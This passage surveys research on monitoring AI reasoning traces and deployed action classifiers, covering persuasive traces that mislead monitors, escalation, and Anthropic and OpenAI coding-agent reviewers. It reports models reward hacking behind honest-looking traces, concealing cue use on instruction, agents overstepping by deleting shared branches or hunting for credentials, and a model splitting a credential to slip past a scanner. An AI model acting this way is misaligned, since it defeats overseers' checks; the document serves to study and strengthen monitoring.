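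In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) gave monitors the final answer alone, the trace alone, or both. (One sentence in the paper describes the answer-only monitor as also seeing the trace, but this seems to be a slip, since the paper's analysis treats it as reading only the final answer.) On eight tasks, they added a cue to the prompt and asked the monitor whether the model's text openly relied on it. In three tasks, the cue was relevant information, such as a user's preference or an extra piece of legal evidence. In the other five, it was the correct answer, presented as the user's guess.

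The scoring follows Guan and colleagues. A model sometimes gets a question right without the cue, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the cue influenced it. The researchers estimate the smallest share of correct answers that must be due to the cue:

R = (success rate with the cue − success rate without it) ÷ success rate with the cue

They then take the share of correct answers that the monitor flags, divide it by R, and cap the result at 100%. Suppose a model answers correctly 80% of the time with the cue and 40% without it, so R is 0.5. If the monitor flags 30% of the correct answers given with the cue, it scores 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or 60%.

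The table shows the scores for Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a small open model, under ordinary prompts.

| Task | Answer only | Trace only | Trace and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal judgment (extra evidence) | 95.6% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Knowledge (extra information) | 80.0% | 98.8% | 100.0% |
| Preference (user's preference) | 83.1% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Health (user's guess) | 4.2% | 55.5% | 57.1% |
| Safety (user's guess) | 4.1% | 28.5% | 31.7% |
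| Engineering (user's guess) | 14.3% | 55.8% | 61.0% |
| Logic (user's guess) | 1.1% | 73.2% | 83.4% |
| Science (user's guess) | 5.0% | 66.2% | 64.8% |
| Average | 35.9% | 72.2% | 74.7% |

The trace could add little when the cue was relevant information, because the model usually referred to it in its answer. When the cue was the user's guess, the model's reliance on it rarely appeared in the answer but often appeared in the trace. Seven other open models also showed a gain on average, with scores 13 to 34 percentage points higher for the trace and answer together than for the answer alone.

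These are large differences, but the score doesn't penalize false alarms, so a monitor that flagged every response would get 100%. Guan and colleagues pair the score with the share of harmless cases that a monitor correctly leaves unflagged. Wang and colleagues report only the score, so their results don't show how much of the gain comes from better discrimination and how much from flagging more readily. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* also omits the second measure, on the grounds that these experiments seldom identify cases in which the cue had no influence.

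The test also gives traces little chance to persuade the monitor. Using a user's guess is not misconduct, so the model had no violation to justify. The monitor knew what to look for and only had to find where the model acknowledged it. On the tasks with a guess, it caught almost nothing from the answers alone, so a trace could overturn few correct verdicts. The experiment therefore measures mostly the benefit of traces, whereas Howe and Carroll measure only the harm. Weighing the benefit against the harm would require a study that shows the same monitor both admissions and justifications, and scores it on both violations and harmless responses.

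The results offer weak evidence that more text can sometimes reassure a monitor. For most of the seven other models, the average score was lower when the monitor saw the trace and the answer than when it saw the trace alone. For the looped model Nanbeige4.2-3B, the score fell from 81.4% to 75.2%. The monitor may have discounted a passing mention of the guess in the trace because a polished answer seemed to solve the problem independently. The drop could also reflect fewer false alarms, and the researchers did not investigate the cause.

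Telling Ouro-2.6B to conceal its use of the cue reduced the average score to 66.5% with the trace and answer together and to 21.6% with the answer alone, so the gain from the trace grew slightly. For all seven of the other models, a warning that a monitor was checking for the guess's influence raised the average trace-only score. Wang and colleagues suggest that this happened because the models discussed the concealment in their traces.

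The gain may be smaller in models that can reason more without writing. A looped language model passes its internal state through the same layers several times before it produces each piece of text. When Wang and colleagues told Ouro-1.4B to conceal the cue, doubling the number of loops from four to eight lowered its trace-only score on the logic task from 77.9% to 41.8%. But scores on five of the eight tasks did not consistently decline, and Nanbeige scored about as well as ordinary models of similar size or depth. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI has reported a substantial drop in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, its current flagship. Press reports suggest that Astra is a looped model, but OpenAI has not confirmed this.

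### How much a trace can add in theory

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, calculate how much a reasoning trace could help an ideal monitor detect a property of a model's output, such as whether code cheats its tests. In their setup, the model writes the trace from the prompt, then writes the output from both. Whether the output has the property depends only on the prompt and the output. The monitor sees the prompt and the trace but not the output, and guesses the most likely value of the property.

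The ideal monitor knows exactly how likely the model is to produce each output after a given trace, and how likely each output is to have the property. For a given prompt, its accuracy is the average, over all the traces the model might write, of

max P(Y | X, Z)

which is the probability of the likelier value of Y given the prompt and that trace. This average can never be lower than max P(Y | X), the accuracy of an ideal monitor that sees only the prompt. In other words, an ideal monitor never loses by reading the trace, because it can ignore a trace that doesn't help.

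Anwar and colleagues write δ for the difference in accuracy between these two ideal monitors and prove that

0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 · I(Y; Z | X))

The conditional mutual information I(Y; Z | X) measures how much the trace reduces uncertainty about the property for someone who already knows the prompt. If it is zero, the trace can't improve accuracy.

Suppose that half of a model's outputs for some prompt are bad and that its traces allow an ideal monitor to be right 60% of the time instead of 50%. If the remaining uncertainty is the same after every trace, the mutual information is about 0.02 (in natural units), and the formula limits the gain in accuracy to √0.04, or 20 percentage points. The ideal monitor gains only 10 points, so the limit can be well above what is achievable. If the traces revealed the truth every time, the mutual information would be about 0.69 and the limit would exceed 100 points,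 so it would not restrict the gain.

Because δ is a difference in accuracy, it can also miss a real benefit when misconduct is rare. Suppose 1% of outputs involve misconduct and the most incriminating traces raise that probability to 40%. A verdict of "harmless" is still more likely to be correct after every trace, so δ is zero, even though an operator would want to investigate the outputs that follow such traces.

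A real monitor falls short of the ideal for two reasons, and the theory limits the resulting loss:

accuracy of the ideal monitor − accuracy of the real one ≤ √(2 · (information gap + elicitation error))

The information gap measures how badly the monitor predicts the model's output from the prompt and the trace. It would be large if the model wrote its trace in a private code. The elicitation error measures how badly the monitor judges whether a known output has the property. It could come from a weak monitor or a vague description of the property. If the two together are large enough, a real monitor can do worse with the trace than an ideal monitor would do with the prompt alone.

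Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to cause most failures with current models, which have little ability to hide their reasoning by encoding it. They count misleading rationalizations as elicitation error. This fits Howe and Carroll's experiment, in which the monitor misjudged the traces even though it was the original version of the model that wrote them and presumably had no trouble understanding them.

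But the formal definition of elicitation error doesn't quite capture persuasion. It compares the monitor's judgement of an output with a perfect evaluator's, and neither judgement depends on the trace. Howe and Carroll's monitor judged the same answer differently after reading the trace, which can't happen under this definition. The theory thus broadly attributes the problem to a failure of judgement rather than comprehension, but doesn't explain when a trace will cause that failure.

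Anwar and colleagues compare the trace with the prompt alone, but the baseline that matters most for oversight is the system's actions, which Davies and Bearman use. Under the theory's assumptions, an ideal monitor that sees the output gains nothing from the trace, because the prompt and output already contain everything relevant to Y. In practice, a trace could still help a monitor that sees the output if the trace is easier to understand, for example because it explains in a sentence what a thousand lines of code do. It could also help if the monitor is looking for something the output doesn't determine, such as the model's motive. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis omits the first possibility and may not apply to the second.

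### Readable traces that omit the misconduct

Anwar and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen models on tasks with a flaw the models could exploit. On difficult mathematics problems, the automatic checker accepted the correct answer or any negative number. In another task, the models had to translate theorems into the formal language Lean, and the checker tested only whether the result compiled. A model could therefore pass by submitting a trivial statement unrelated to the theorem.

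On both tasks, the models learned to write traces that read like honest attempts, with correct intermediate steps, and then gave outputs that exploited the flaw. This happened even when the reward depended only on success at the task, not on the trace. The monitor, another Qwen model of the same size, became much less accurate. GPT-5.4 mini rated the final traces almost perfectly readable, at 4.0 out of 4 on both tasks, but gave them only 2.1 for mathematics and 1.0 for Lean on how completely they covered the reasoning needed to reach the output.

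The monitor never saw the outputs, which is a serious handicap on tasks like these, because a trivial theorem is easy to spot in the output even when the trace before it is convincing. The result is therefore a reason not to replace the output with the trace, but it provides no evidence about monitors that read both. Adding a reward for traces that made the output easier to predict kept the monitor's accuracy high in the mathematics experiment and reduced cheating on both tasks.

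These omissions could mean that the models didn't need their traces to reach their answers. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* tests this possibility. In one of its experiments, models from the Qwen and Gemma families diagnosed patients from symptoms, laboratory values and personal characteristics. The researchers looked at cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without a trace, so that it couldn't have reached the answer before writing one. They then removed one characteristic at a time to measure how much less often the model gave that diagnosis.

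By the same calculation as R above, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses, and one clinical attribute influenced at least 24%. The traces almost never mentioned either influence. As a possible explanation, the paper suggests that a model might need the trace to convert the laboratory values into familiar units, but then take the patient's age into account in a single internal step that leaves nothing in the text. The model would need the trace to reach the answer, but not to use the patient's age, which is what the monitor is meant to detect.

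The researchers expect monitoring to become reliable when the misconduct itself takes many consecutive steps of written reasoning. They cite an experiment by Emmons and colleagues (2025) that probably met this condition, where monitoring was nearly perfect. A complicated plan to sabotage a project might also meet it, but a slight bias in a diagnosis or hiring decision might not. A trace that omits an influence on the output is worse than no trace only if the rest of the text reassures the monitor about an output it would otherwise have questioned.

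### Traces that help the model but contain errors

A trace may also contain mistakes that have no effect on the answer. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, 2026) studied this with artificial word problems for which a program can check every step. They trained small models of 124 million parameters, roughly the size of GPT-2, on problems that took up to 15 operations to solve, each paired with a valid trace, and then tested the models on harder problems.

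The traces helped the models find the answers. On problems with 20 operations, a model trained with valid traces answered 83.3% correctly, compared with 18.0% for a model trained to give only the answer. Always answering zero would have scored about 15%. But as the problems got harder, more of the correct answers came with an invalid trace.

| Operations in the problem | Correct, trained with traces | Correct, trained without traces | Correct answers with an invalid trace |
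|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 24.7% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 18.0% | 7.5% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 17.7% | 31.6% |

(The last column covers only the model trained with traces.)

On the hardest problems, just over half of these invalid traces had no syntax or arithmetic errors. In nearly all of them, a step used the wrong quantity. For example, a step might need the number of salivary glands in each manatee but use the number of manatees in each salt marsh, which happens to have the same value. The sum and everything after it are correct. To notice the mistake, a reader has to compare the step with the original problem.

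The researchers also trained a model on traces in which the opening sentences, about a fifth of the text, had the right words and numbers in random order. The model learned to begin its own traces with similarly scrambled text, and none of them passed the checks. It still solved 60.1% of the hardest problems, slightly more than the model trained on valid traces. So a model can depend on text that is not a valid derivation of its answer.

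These findings provide little evidence of how often the traces of large models are invalid, because the models were tiny, the problems were artificial, and some of the correct answers must have been lucky. Puduppully and colleagues did not test a monitor. Their models also had no misconduct to conceal, so a flaw in a trace need not be a sign of misconduct. A monitor that treated every invalid step as suspicious would have raised false alarms on nearly a third of the correct answers to the hardest problems, while one that only checked whether the text looked orderly would have missed about half of the flaws. The increase from 0.5% to 31.6% also suggests that developers should not assume that traces which are reliable on familiar tasks will be reliable on harder ones.

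Current monitors often miss such flaws when they can't consult the right answer. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had eight language models look for errors in solutions to difficult physics problems. The models' average balanced accuracy was only 0.637, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

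## Countermeasures tested in experiments

Most studies of countermeasures emphasise how many errors human or model reviewers accepted. A drop in that number may mean the reviewers became better at finding errors, or only that they became stricter.

### Making people think before they accept

Cognitive forcing functions interrupt a person's quick judgement so that they reason about the decision. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where a rule might require a doctor to consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis. A designer can hold back AI advice or have the person commit to an answer before seeing it, which gives the person something to compare the advice with.

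In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that forcing functions reduced overreliance compared with simply showing people explanations. But people tended to like and trust a system less when they performed better with it. The benefit was greater for people with a high "need for cognition", who enjoy effortful thinking.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing functions failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into assessments of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. They failed particularly for people with a low need for cognition. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites evidence that forcing functions may even worsen automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice uncritically.

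*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo et al., 2024) tested three other interventions on 400 crowd workers. Each participant answered two LSAT questions and estimated the number of objects in two pictures, first alone and then again after seeing advice from GPT-4o. The researchers selected equal amounts of good and bad advice. The control group saw a recommendation with an explanation. A second group also saw a disclaimer reminding them to verify the advice. For a third group, the researchers highlighted words to which GPT-4o had assigned a low probability. The fourth group received the intervention closest to cognitive forcing, an argument that didn't state the answer, so they had to work out which answer it supported.

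None of the three interventions significantly improved performance on either task. Across all groups, participants got 36.0% of the LSAT questions right on their own and 46.1% after seeing the advice. Someone who always copied the advice would have got about half right, and someone who always chose correctly between their own answer and the advice would have got 62.1%. People who have already committed to an answer can therefore still be poor at deciding when to change it. Since everyone answered first, the experiment can't show whether answering first helped.

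Bo and colleagues also looked at the cases where a participant's first answer differed from the advice, and calculated

appropriate reliance ratio = share of good advice followed ÷ share of bad advice followed

On the LSAT questions, only the disclaimer raised this ratio significantly. But a reader can raise the ratio just by becoming stricter. When the invented reviewer in the first section became readier to accept, the ratio fell from 2.0 to 1.6 although d′ stayed the same. A warning that restored the original criterion would bring the ratio back to 2.0 without improving discriminability. In the estimation task, the disclaimer made participants give less weight to the advice overall, as a stricter criterion would. Bo and colleagues caution that people may learn to ignore a disclaimer that appears on every response.

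### Arguments for and against the answer

In the experiment with exam questions, Palod and colleagues showed one group a post-hoc explanation with arguments for and against DeepSeek R1's answer. They compare this to peer review, where reviewers list a paper's strengths and weaknesses and an editor weighs them. This kind of explanation gives readers a case against the answer, so they don't have to think of one themselves.

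Readers of the two-sided explanation accepted 67.7% of correct answers and 46.9% of wrong ones. In Palod and colleagues' data, people told right answers from wrong ones about equally well with this explanation (d′ of about 0.54) and with the raw trace (0.57), and accuracy was also practically the same. The paper nevertheless concludes that only the two-sided explanation improved this ability. The two groups differed more clearly in how willing they were to accept an answer. The criterion, which is lower when people accept more readily, was −0.39 with the trace and −0.19 with the two-sided explanation, about the same as for people who saw the answer alone (−0.18).

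The sample is too small to show which of the two texts is better. If we treat each judgement as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in d′ runs from about −0.5 to 0.5, so either text could be considerably better. The gain of 0.38 over the answer alone is also uncertain, with an interval of roughly −0.1 to 0.9. Even the difference in the criterion could be due to chance.

In the fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues, arguments for both sides raised c compared with a one-sided explanation but left d′ almost unchanged. In the exam experiment, c rose from −0.42 with the one-sided explanation to −0.19 when both sides were argued, and d′ rose only from 0.44 to 0.54. Both results suggest that adding the opposing case mostly undoes the shift toward acceptance that a one-sided explanation causes.

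Two-sided explanations may have another advantage, which shows up in how helpful readers found them. The published percentages imply the following counts:

| Reader's view of the two-sided explanation | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 53 of 73 (73%) | 30 of 66 (45%) | 0.7 |
| Not helpful | 12 of 23 (52%) | 15 of 30 (50%) | 0.1 |

So with the two-sided text, the readers who felt helped were the ones who could tell right answers from wrong ones, while with the trace it was the dissatisfied readers. If this pattern held up, an operator could put more weight on a reviewer's sense of having understood. However, the pattern rests on only 53 judgements in the second row, and participants gave these ratings after judging the answer.

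### Interfaces that make the steps easier to check

*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) changed the layout of the reasoning. Undergraduates checked ten worked solutions to school-level word problems, each four to seven steps long. Nine contained an error of a known type, such as a missing step or a wrong unit conversion. One group read plain text. The others used one of three interactive versions, which presented the steps as text, as pseudo-code, or as a diagram with arrows connecting the quantities. All three had a panel that kept the problem in view, listed its key quantities, and gave each its own colour, so a reader could check a step against the problem without searching for the numbers.

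| Format | Judged the solution correctly | Found the faulty step | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Interactive pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Interactive diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

The first column can't show whether participants got better at telling correct solutions from wrong ones or just called more solutions wrong, because a participant who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, more than any group. Each participant saw only one correct solution, so the rate of false alarms (correct solutions called wrong) can be estimated from only about 30 judgements per format.

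The second column is better evidence, since someone who rejects a solution without finding the error would usually name the wrong step. The 19-point gap between the diagram and plain text therefore suggests that the diagram did help people find errors. This fits the maze experiments, where people caught more mistakes when an explanation made them cheap to check. (The paper gives an identical overall test statistic for accuracy, error location and time, almost certainly a reporting mistake, but its separate comparisons with plain text also favour the interactive versions on the first two. The differences in time were not significant.)

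The benefit may not carry over to the traces of recent models. The students in Zhou and colleagues' study could have solved the problems themselves, every error was in a visible step, and the solutions were short. A diagram of a trace with hundreds of steps could be as hard to follow as the text. The researchers also used a language model to convert the reasoning into each format. A reviewer who relied on such a conversion would have to trust that the model had not dropped or repaired a faulty step.

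### Instructions to model judges

Cai and colleagues tested five countermeasures on ten of their image judges. Each countermeasure was a single sentence added to the judge's instructions. The table below covers judgements of answers that came with deliberately persuasive texts. The values in the d′ and c columns come from applying the formulas to the average rejection rates.

| What the judge saw or had to do | Rejected wrong answers | Rejected correct answers | d′ | c |
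|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 40.2% | 22.5% | 0.51 | −0.50 |
| Explanation, no added instruction | 24.4% | 11.3% | 0.52 | −0.95 |
| Be conservative about accepting | 30.4% | 14.3% | 0.55 | −0.79 |
| Work out your own answer first | 27.5% | 13.3% | 0.51 | −0.86 |
| Warning that the explanation may bias you | 25.3% | 11.7% | 0.53 | −0.93 |
| Warning that the explanation may be persuasive | 25.2% | 11.2% | 0.55 | −0.94 |
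| Summarise the explanation first | 24.2% | 11.8% | 0.49 | −0.94 |

Cai and colleagues report that telling judges to be conservative raised the rejection rate for wrong answers by 6.0 percentage points (a relative increase of 25%), and having them answer first raised it by 3.1 points (13%). Explanations had lowered the rate by 15.8 points, so even the more effective instruction recovered less than two fifths of the loss. The two warnings and the summary made almost no difference on average.

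Both instructions also led judges to reject more correct answers. Judges that saw the same explanations without an added instruction rejected 11.3% of correct answers, compared with 14.3% for judges told to be conservative and 13.3% for judges that answered first. The paper reports that acceptance of correct answers rose by 11% and 12%, but those figures are relative to judges that saw no explanation.

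On average, then, the two instructions made judges stricter without making them noticeably better at distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones. With these averages, the conservative instruction improves overall accuracy only if more than a third of the answers are wrong. Below that share, the additional correct answers it rejects outnumber the additional errors it catches. A developer may still accept that trade-off if missing an error does much more harm than rejecting a correct answer.

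The instructions had much the same effect on judges that saw GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning traces instead of persuasive texts. The conservative instruction raised the rejection rate for wrong answers from 24.1% to 30.8% and for correct answers from 9.8% to 13.7%, while d′ stayed at 0.59.

The effect of the conservative instruction varied widely between judges. With persuasive texts, Gemma 3-4B and Gemma 3-12B account for about three quarters of the average gain. The other eight judges improved by only 2 points on average, and InternVL3.5-8B rejected slightly fewer wrong answers with the instruction than without it. Gemma 3-12B's rejection of wrong answers rose from 25.8% to 48.5%, which was higher than its rate without any explanation. But its rejection of correct answers also rose, from 9.8% to 24.8%, and its d′ stayed at 0.64.

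Answering first may help more when the judge can answer the question correctly. When shown reasoning traces, Gemini 3 Flash, which answered the most questions correctly, rejected 37.5% of wrong answers with this instruction, up from 30.2% without it. It still rejected 3.6% of correct answers, so it seems to have become better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Gemma 3-27B, which answered only 40.6% of the questions correctly, rejected fewer wrong answers (28.1%, down from 32.3%) and more correct ones (21.4%, up from 9.5%). A judge that reaches a wrong answer has a reason to reject the right one. But each of these changes involves about ten answers or fewer, and Gemma 3-12B, which was no better than Gemma 3-27B at answering the questions, didn't get worse.

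The instruction to answer first also differs from cognitive forcing as tested on people, because the judge's prompt already contained the explanation. The judge was supposed to work out its answer independently, but the explanation could still influence it.

More specific instructions may work better than general caution. When Park and colleagues gave models a list of the types of error to look for, the models detected many more omissions without raising more false alarms. Those models were looking for flaws in an argument, though, while an image judge has to find a conflict between an argument and a picture.

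### Larger monitors and escalation

The most effective countermeasure Howe and Carroll tried was using a more capable monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which the traces hardly ever misled. But they don't report how many harmless responses Gemini flagged, so we can't tell whether it was better at distinguishing harmful responses from harmless ones or just stricter.

They argue that using a larger model with reasoning enabled to monitor every output would be too expensive. Developers normally use monitors much smaller than the models being monitored, because small monitors are fast and cheap. Howe and Carroll could easily find a more capable monitor because their monitored model had only 8 billion parameters, but a developer's best model has no stronger model to monitor it. The strong judges tested by Tu and colleagues also lost much of their resistance when they read traces by stronger writers.

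Escalation is a way to use an expensive monitor sparingly. A small monitor checks everything and passes suspicious cases to a larger one. The share of misconduct that the system catches is then

share of bad cases the small monitor passes on × share of those the large monitor flags

The large monitor can correct the small one's false alarms, but it never reviews what the small one approved. If the share of bad cases that the small monitor escalates falls from 60% to 43% because of a reassuring trace, the system can catch at most 43% of them, however good the large monitor is. Howe and Carroll raise this objection themselves, noting that a small monitor convinced by the model's reasoning is unlikely to escalate. They didn't build an escalation system, so they didn't test this experimentally.

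Operators could have the small monitor escalate at a lower level of suspicion, which would help if the trace had weakened the monitor's suspicion without removing it. Howe and Carroll's monitor gave only a yes-or-no verdict, so we can't tell how much doubt remained. Lowering the threshold also means running the large monitor more often. Under the bell-curve model, a small monitor with a d′ of 1.1 would have to escalate 57% of harmless cases to escalate 90% of bad ones. If misconduct is rare, the large monitor would then read more than half of all traffic.

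### Judging the actions before reading the trace

A monitor could also record a verdict on the system's actions before it reads the reasoning. The trace can't influence that first verdict, and the monitor still gets to see any admission the trace contains. (Operators could withhold the trace altogether, but they would lose the admissions.)

Howe and Carroll's experiment comes close to testing this, because the small monitor judged each response separately with and without the trace. If operators had flagged every response that the monitor flagged either time, they would have caught all the violations the paper counts as cases where the trace misled the monitor, since by definition the monitor had flagged these from the answer alone. In the previous section's invented example, where the traces lowered the number of violations caught from 24 to 19, combining the two judgments would catch 27,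 which is the original 24 plus the 3 that the monitor caught only with the trace.

Combining the two verdicts also adds false alarms. If the monitor flags 20% of harmless responses when it sees only the answer and 10% when it also sees the trace, the combined rate is between 20% and 30%. Howe and Carroll don't report verdicts on harmless responses, so we can't tell from their data whether the combined monitor would have a higher d′ or just a stricter criterion.

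Having a monitor judge the actions before it reads the trace helps only if the first verdict is kept. A monitor that can overwrite that verdict after reading the trace is like the participants in the experiment by Bo and colleagues, who answered alone and then revised their answers, often badly. The first verdict also adds little when the actions reveal almost nothing. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, monitors that saw only the answer seldom detected that a model had relied on a user's guess.

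### Checking the trace against records

A reviewer can also compare the claims in a trace with independent evidence. For example, if an agent writes in its trace that all tests passed, the reviewer can check the test log. This should improve discriminability, because only false claims will conflict with the record.

Experiments partly support giving reviewers evidence to consult. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, links to sources raised people's d′. Cai and colleagues tested 11 of their judges with both the real image and a blank one. When the judges read reasoning traces, their d′, calculated from the average rejection rates, was about 0.55 with the real image and 0.24 with the blank one.

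But even when the judges could see the real image, adding the traces made them readier to accept, lowering c from −0.42 to −0.95. A judge that can see the evidence may not compare every claim with it.

Cai and colleagues also asked five judges to assess the answer's correctness, its grounding in the image and the quality of the explanation together. Showing a plain justification lowered the rejection of wrong answers by 8.3 points under this instruction and by 12.8 points under the usual one. With the justification shown, the judges rejected 35.3% of wrong answers under the new instruction and 33.6% under the usual one, and 12.8% of correct answers under both. This is at most a slight improvement, from a test with only 100 answers, and one of the five judges rejected fewer wrong answers under the new instruction. The instruction didn't make the judges check the explanation claim by claim,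 so a stricter procedure might work better.

Such a procedure would still miss persuasion that contains no false statement. In Howe and Carroll's experiment, the model that chose an immediate payoff wrote that it might not need the larger sum in a year. No record contradicts that sentence, so a monitor can object to it only by judging that the model gave a weak consideration too much weight.

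## What deployed monitors are shown

Companies that sell coding agents have already had to decide what their monitors read. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one such decision. Claude Code lets Claude models write code and run commands on a user's computer, and it normally asks the user to approve each command or file change. In auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, a classifier makes most of these approval decisions. The classifier is a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, instructed to block dangerous actions that the user hasn't authorised.

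### A classifier that doesn't read the agent's prose

The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands. Anthropic strips out the agent's own messages, the descriptions attached to its commands, and its tool results, such as the contents of files and web pages. It removes the agent's prose to keep the agent from persuading the classifier, for example by writing that an action is "safe because the user implicitly approved it earlier". It removes the tool results mainly because they may contain instructions planted by an attacker, a technique known as prompt injection.

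An agent can mislead the classifier without intending to. Anthropic tuned the classifier to catch honest mistakes and overeager behaviour, in which the agent tries to help but does more than the user authorised. In one case from its incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" and the agent started deleting branches on the shared server. In another, an agent that couldn't log in to a service began searching the computer for other credentials. An agent may sincerely believe its justification for such an action, but Howe and Carroll's work on motivated reasoning shows that the justification could still mislead a monitor.

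The classifier works in two stages. It first gives a yes-or-no verdict without reasoning, under instructions to block when in doubt. If the verdict is to block, the classifier processes the same material again and reasons before deciding.

| | False alarms on 10,000 ordinary actions | Missed, of 52 real overeager actions | Missed, of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
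| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage clears about 95% of the first stage's false alarms, but it also clears about 11% of the overeager actions that the first stage caught. Calculated from these rates, d′ rises from about 2.9 to 3.6 and c falls from 0.07 to −0.85. So the second stage seems to make the classifier both better at telling dangerous actions from harmless ones and more likely to approve actions in general.

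With only 52 real cases, the 17% miss rate has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The cases also come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The test therefore omits dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for the classifier to detect.

Howe and Carroll objected to escalation systems because a reassuring trace could stop a small monitor from passing a case on. That can't happen here, since neither stage reads the trace.

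### Evidence for leaving the prose out

Anthropic also tried a version of the classifier that saw the agent's messages and the tool results. This version did worse on the overeager actions, though Anthropic doesn't report by how much. Anthropic suspects that a shorter transcript is easier to read and gives the agent's framing less chance to influence the verdict.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the agent's prose, because Anthropic added the messages and the tool results together. Pages of tool output could have distracted the classifier even if the prose had no effect. Separating the two effects would require testing each addition alone. The test set also contains only dangerous actions, so the drop could mean that the classifier approved all actions more readily, rather than that it became worse at telling dangerous actions from safe ones.

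A third version, which saw only the agent's commands, missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had clearly asked for. The user's messages therefore also make the classifier more likely to approve actions, but it needs them because a deletion that one user wanted could be disastrous for another.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier misread these messages. It detected the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to shared code), and the agent tries to force-push, which overwrites the code's history on the server. The action is related to the request, but the user didn't mention overwriting anything. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that approval as covering the new one. In both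 kinds of case, it didn't check whether the apparent consent covered the action. Removing the agent's prose can't prevent this mistake, because the misleading text comes from the user. Anthropic tried to correct it by changing the prompt but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

Some of the agent's text may still reach the classifier, because the agent writes the commands and its scripts can contain comments. Anthropic instructs the classifier to judge a command by its real effect rather than its wording, but doesn't report whether comments influence its decisions. An agent can also hand part of its task to a subagent. The classifier that monitors the subagent then receives the first agent's instructions in place of the user's, so whatever the first agent asks for looks authorised. To prevent this, Anthropic runs the classifier when the agent delegates the task, while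 the classifier can still compare the task with the user's request.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes later changes that give the classifier more evidence from outside the agent. The classifier receives information about whether a destination is public or private before the agent sends code there, and about which unsaved changes a command could discard before the agent runs it. A reviewer could use records like these to check a trace, and they don't depend on the agent's account of what it is doing.

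Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the effect of this extra context by inserting synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the improved classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic doesn't report how false alarms changed in this test, so some of the improvement could come from the classifier flagging more readily.

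### What the classifier can't see

A classifier that doesn't read the agent's reasoning can't catch misconduct that appears only there. Anthropic therefore calls such classifiers and reasoning-trace monitoring "complementary". The classifier may block an action by a model that hides its intentions, and monitoring the trace may reveal the purpose of a model whose actions look harmless.

The missing text also hides where the agent got its information. If an agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the name or made it up. The classifier also doesn't review edits to files inside the user's project, because people can inspect and reverse them later. Someone reading the code would therefore have to catch any defect the agent introduced there.

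OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which a model's reasoning revealed the purpose of its actions. After a security scanner blocked one of OpenAI's models from using a credential, the model split the credential into pieces that the scanner didn't recognise and reassembled them later. Each step could look acceptable by itself, but the model stated in both its reasoning and its messages to the user that it was doing this to get past the scanner. A monitor that saw only the commands would have had to infer that purpose.

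### Monitors that read more

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a feature much like auto mode. Codex works inside a sandbox, which restricts the files and networks it can reach, and a separate reviewer decides whether it may act outside the sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer sees the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, its tool calls and their outputs, but not its hidden reasoning. The reviewer thus sees much of the text that Anthropic removes. OpenAI neither explains there why it leaves out the reasoning nor mentions persuasion.

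Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that the reviewer approved 99.1% of requests in a sample that users had already approved and refused 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. Anthropic's classifier caught about 83% of overeager actions in a small set of real cases. Because the test cases differ, the gap provides no evidence about whether reading the agent's messages helps or hurts. Trębacz and colleagues didn't report testing the reviewer without those messages. They found cases in which someone could mislead the reviewer into approving a command, but they don't explain what misled it.

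Both systems give the agent a reason when they refuse an action, which could matter for persuasion. A Codex agent could answer the objection in its next message, which the reviewer would read. In auto mode, the agent has to find another way to do the task or get the user's agreement. Trębacz and colleagues watch for attempts to game the reviewer and stop the agent after repeated refusals. They warn that the reviewer does not protect against a model that strategically hides its intent, and recommend other safeguards for that case, including monitoring the chain of thought.

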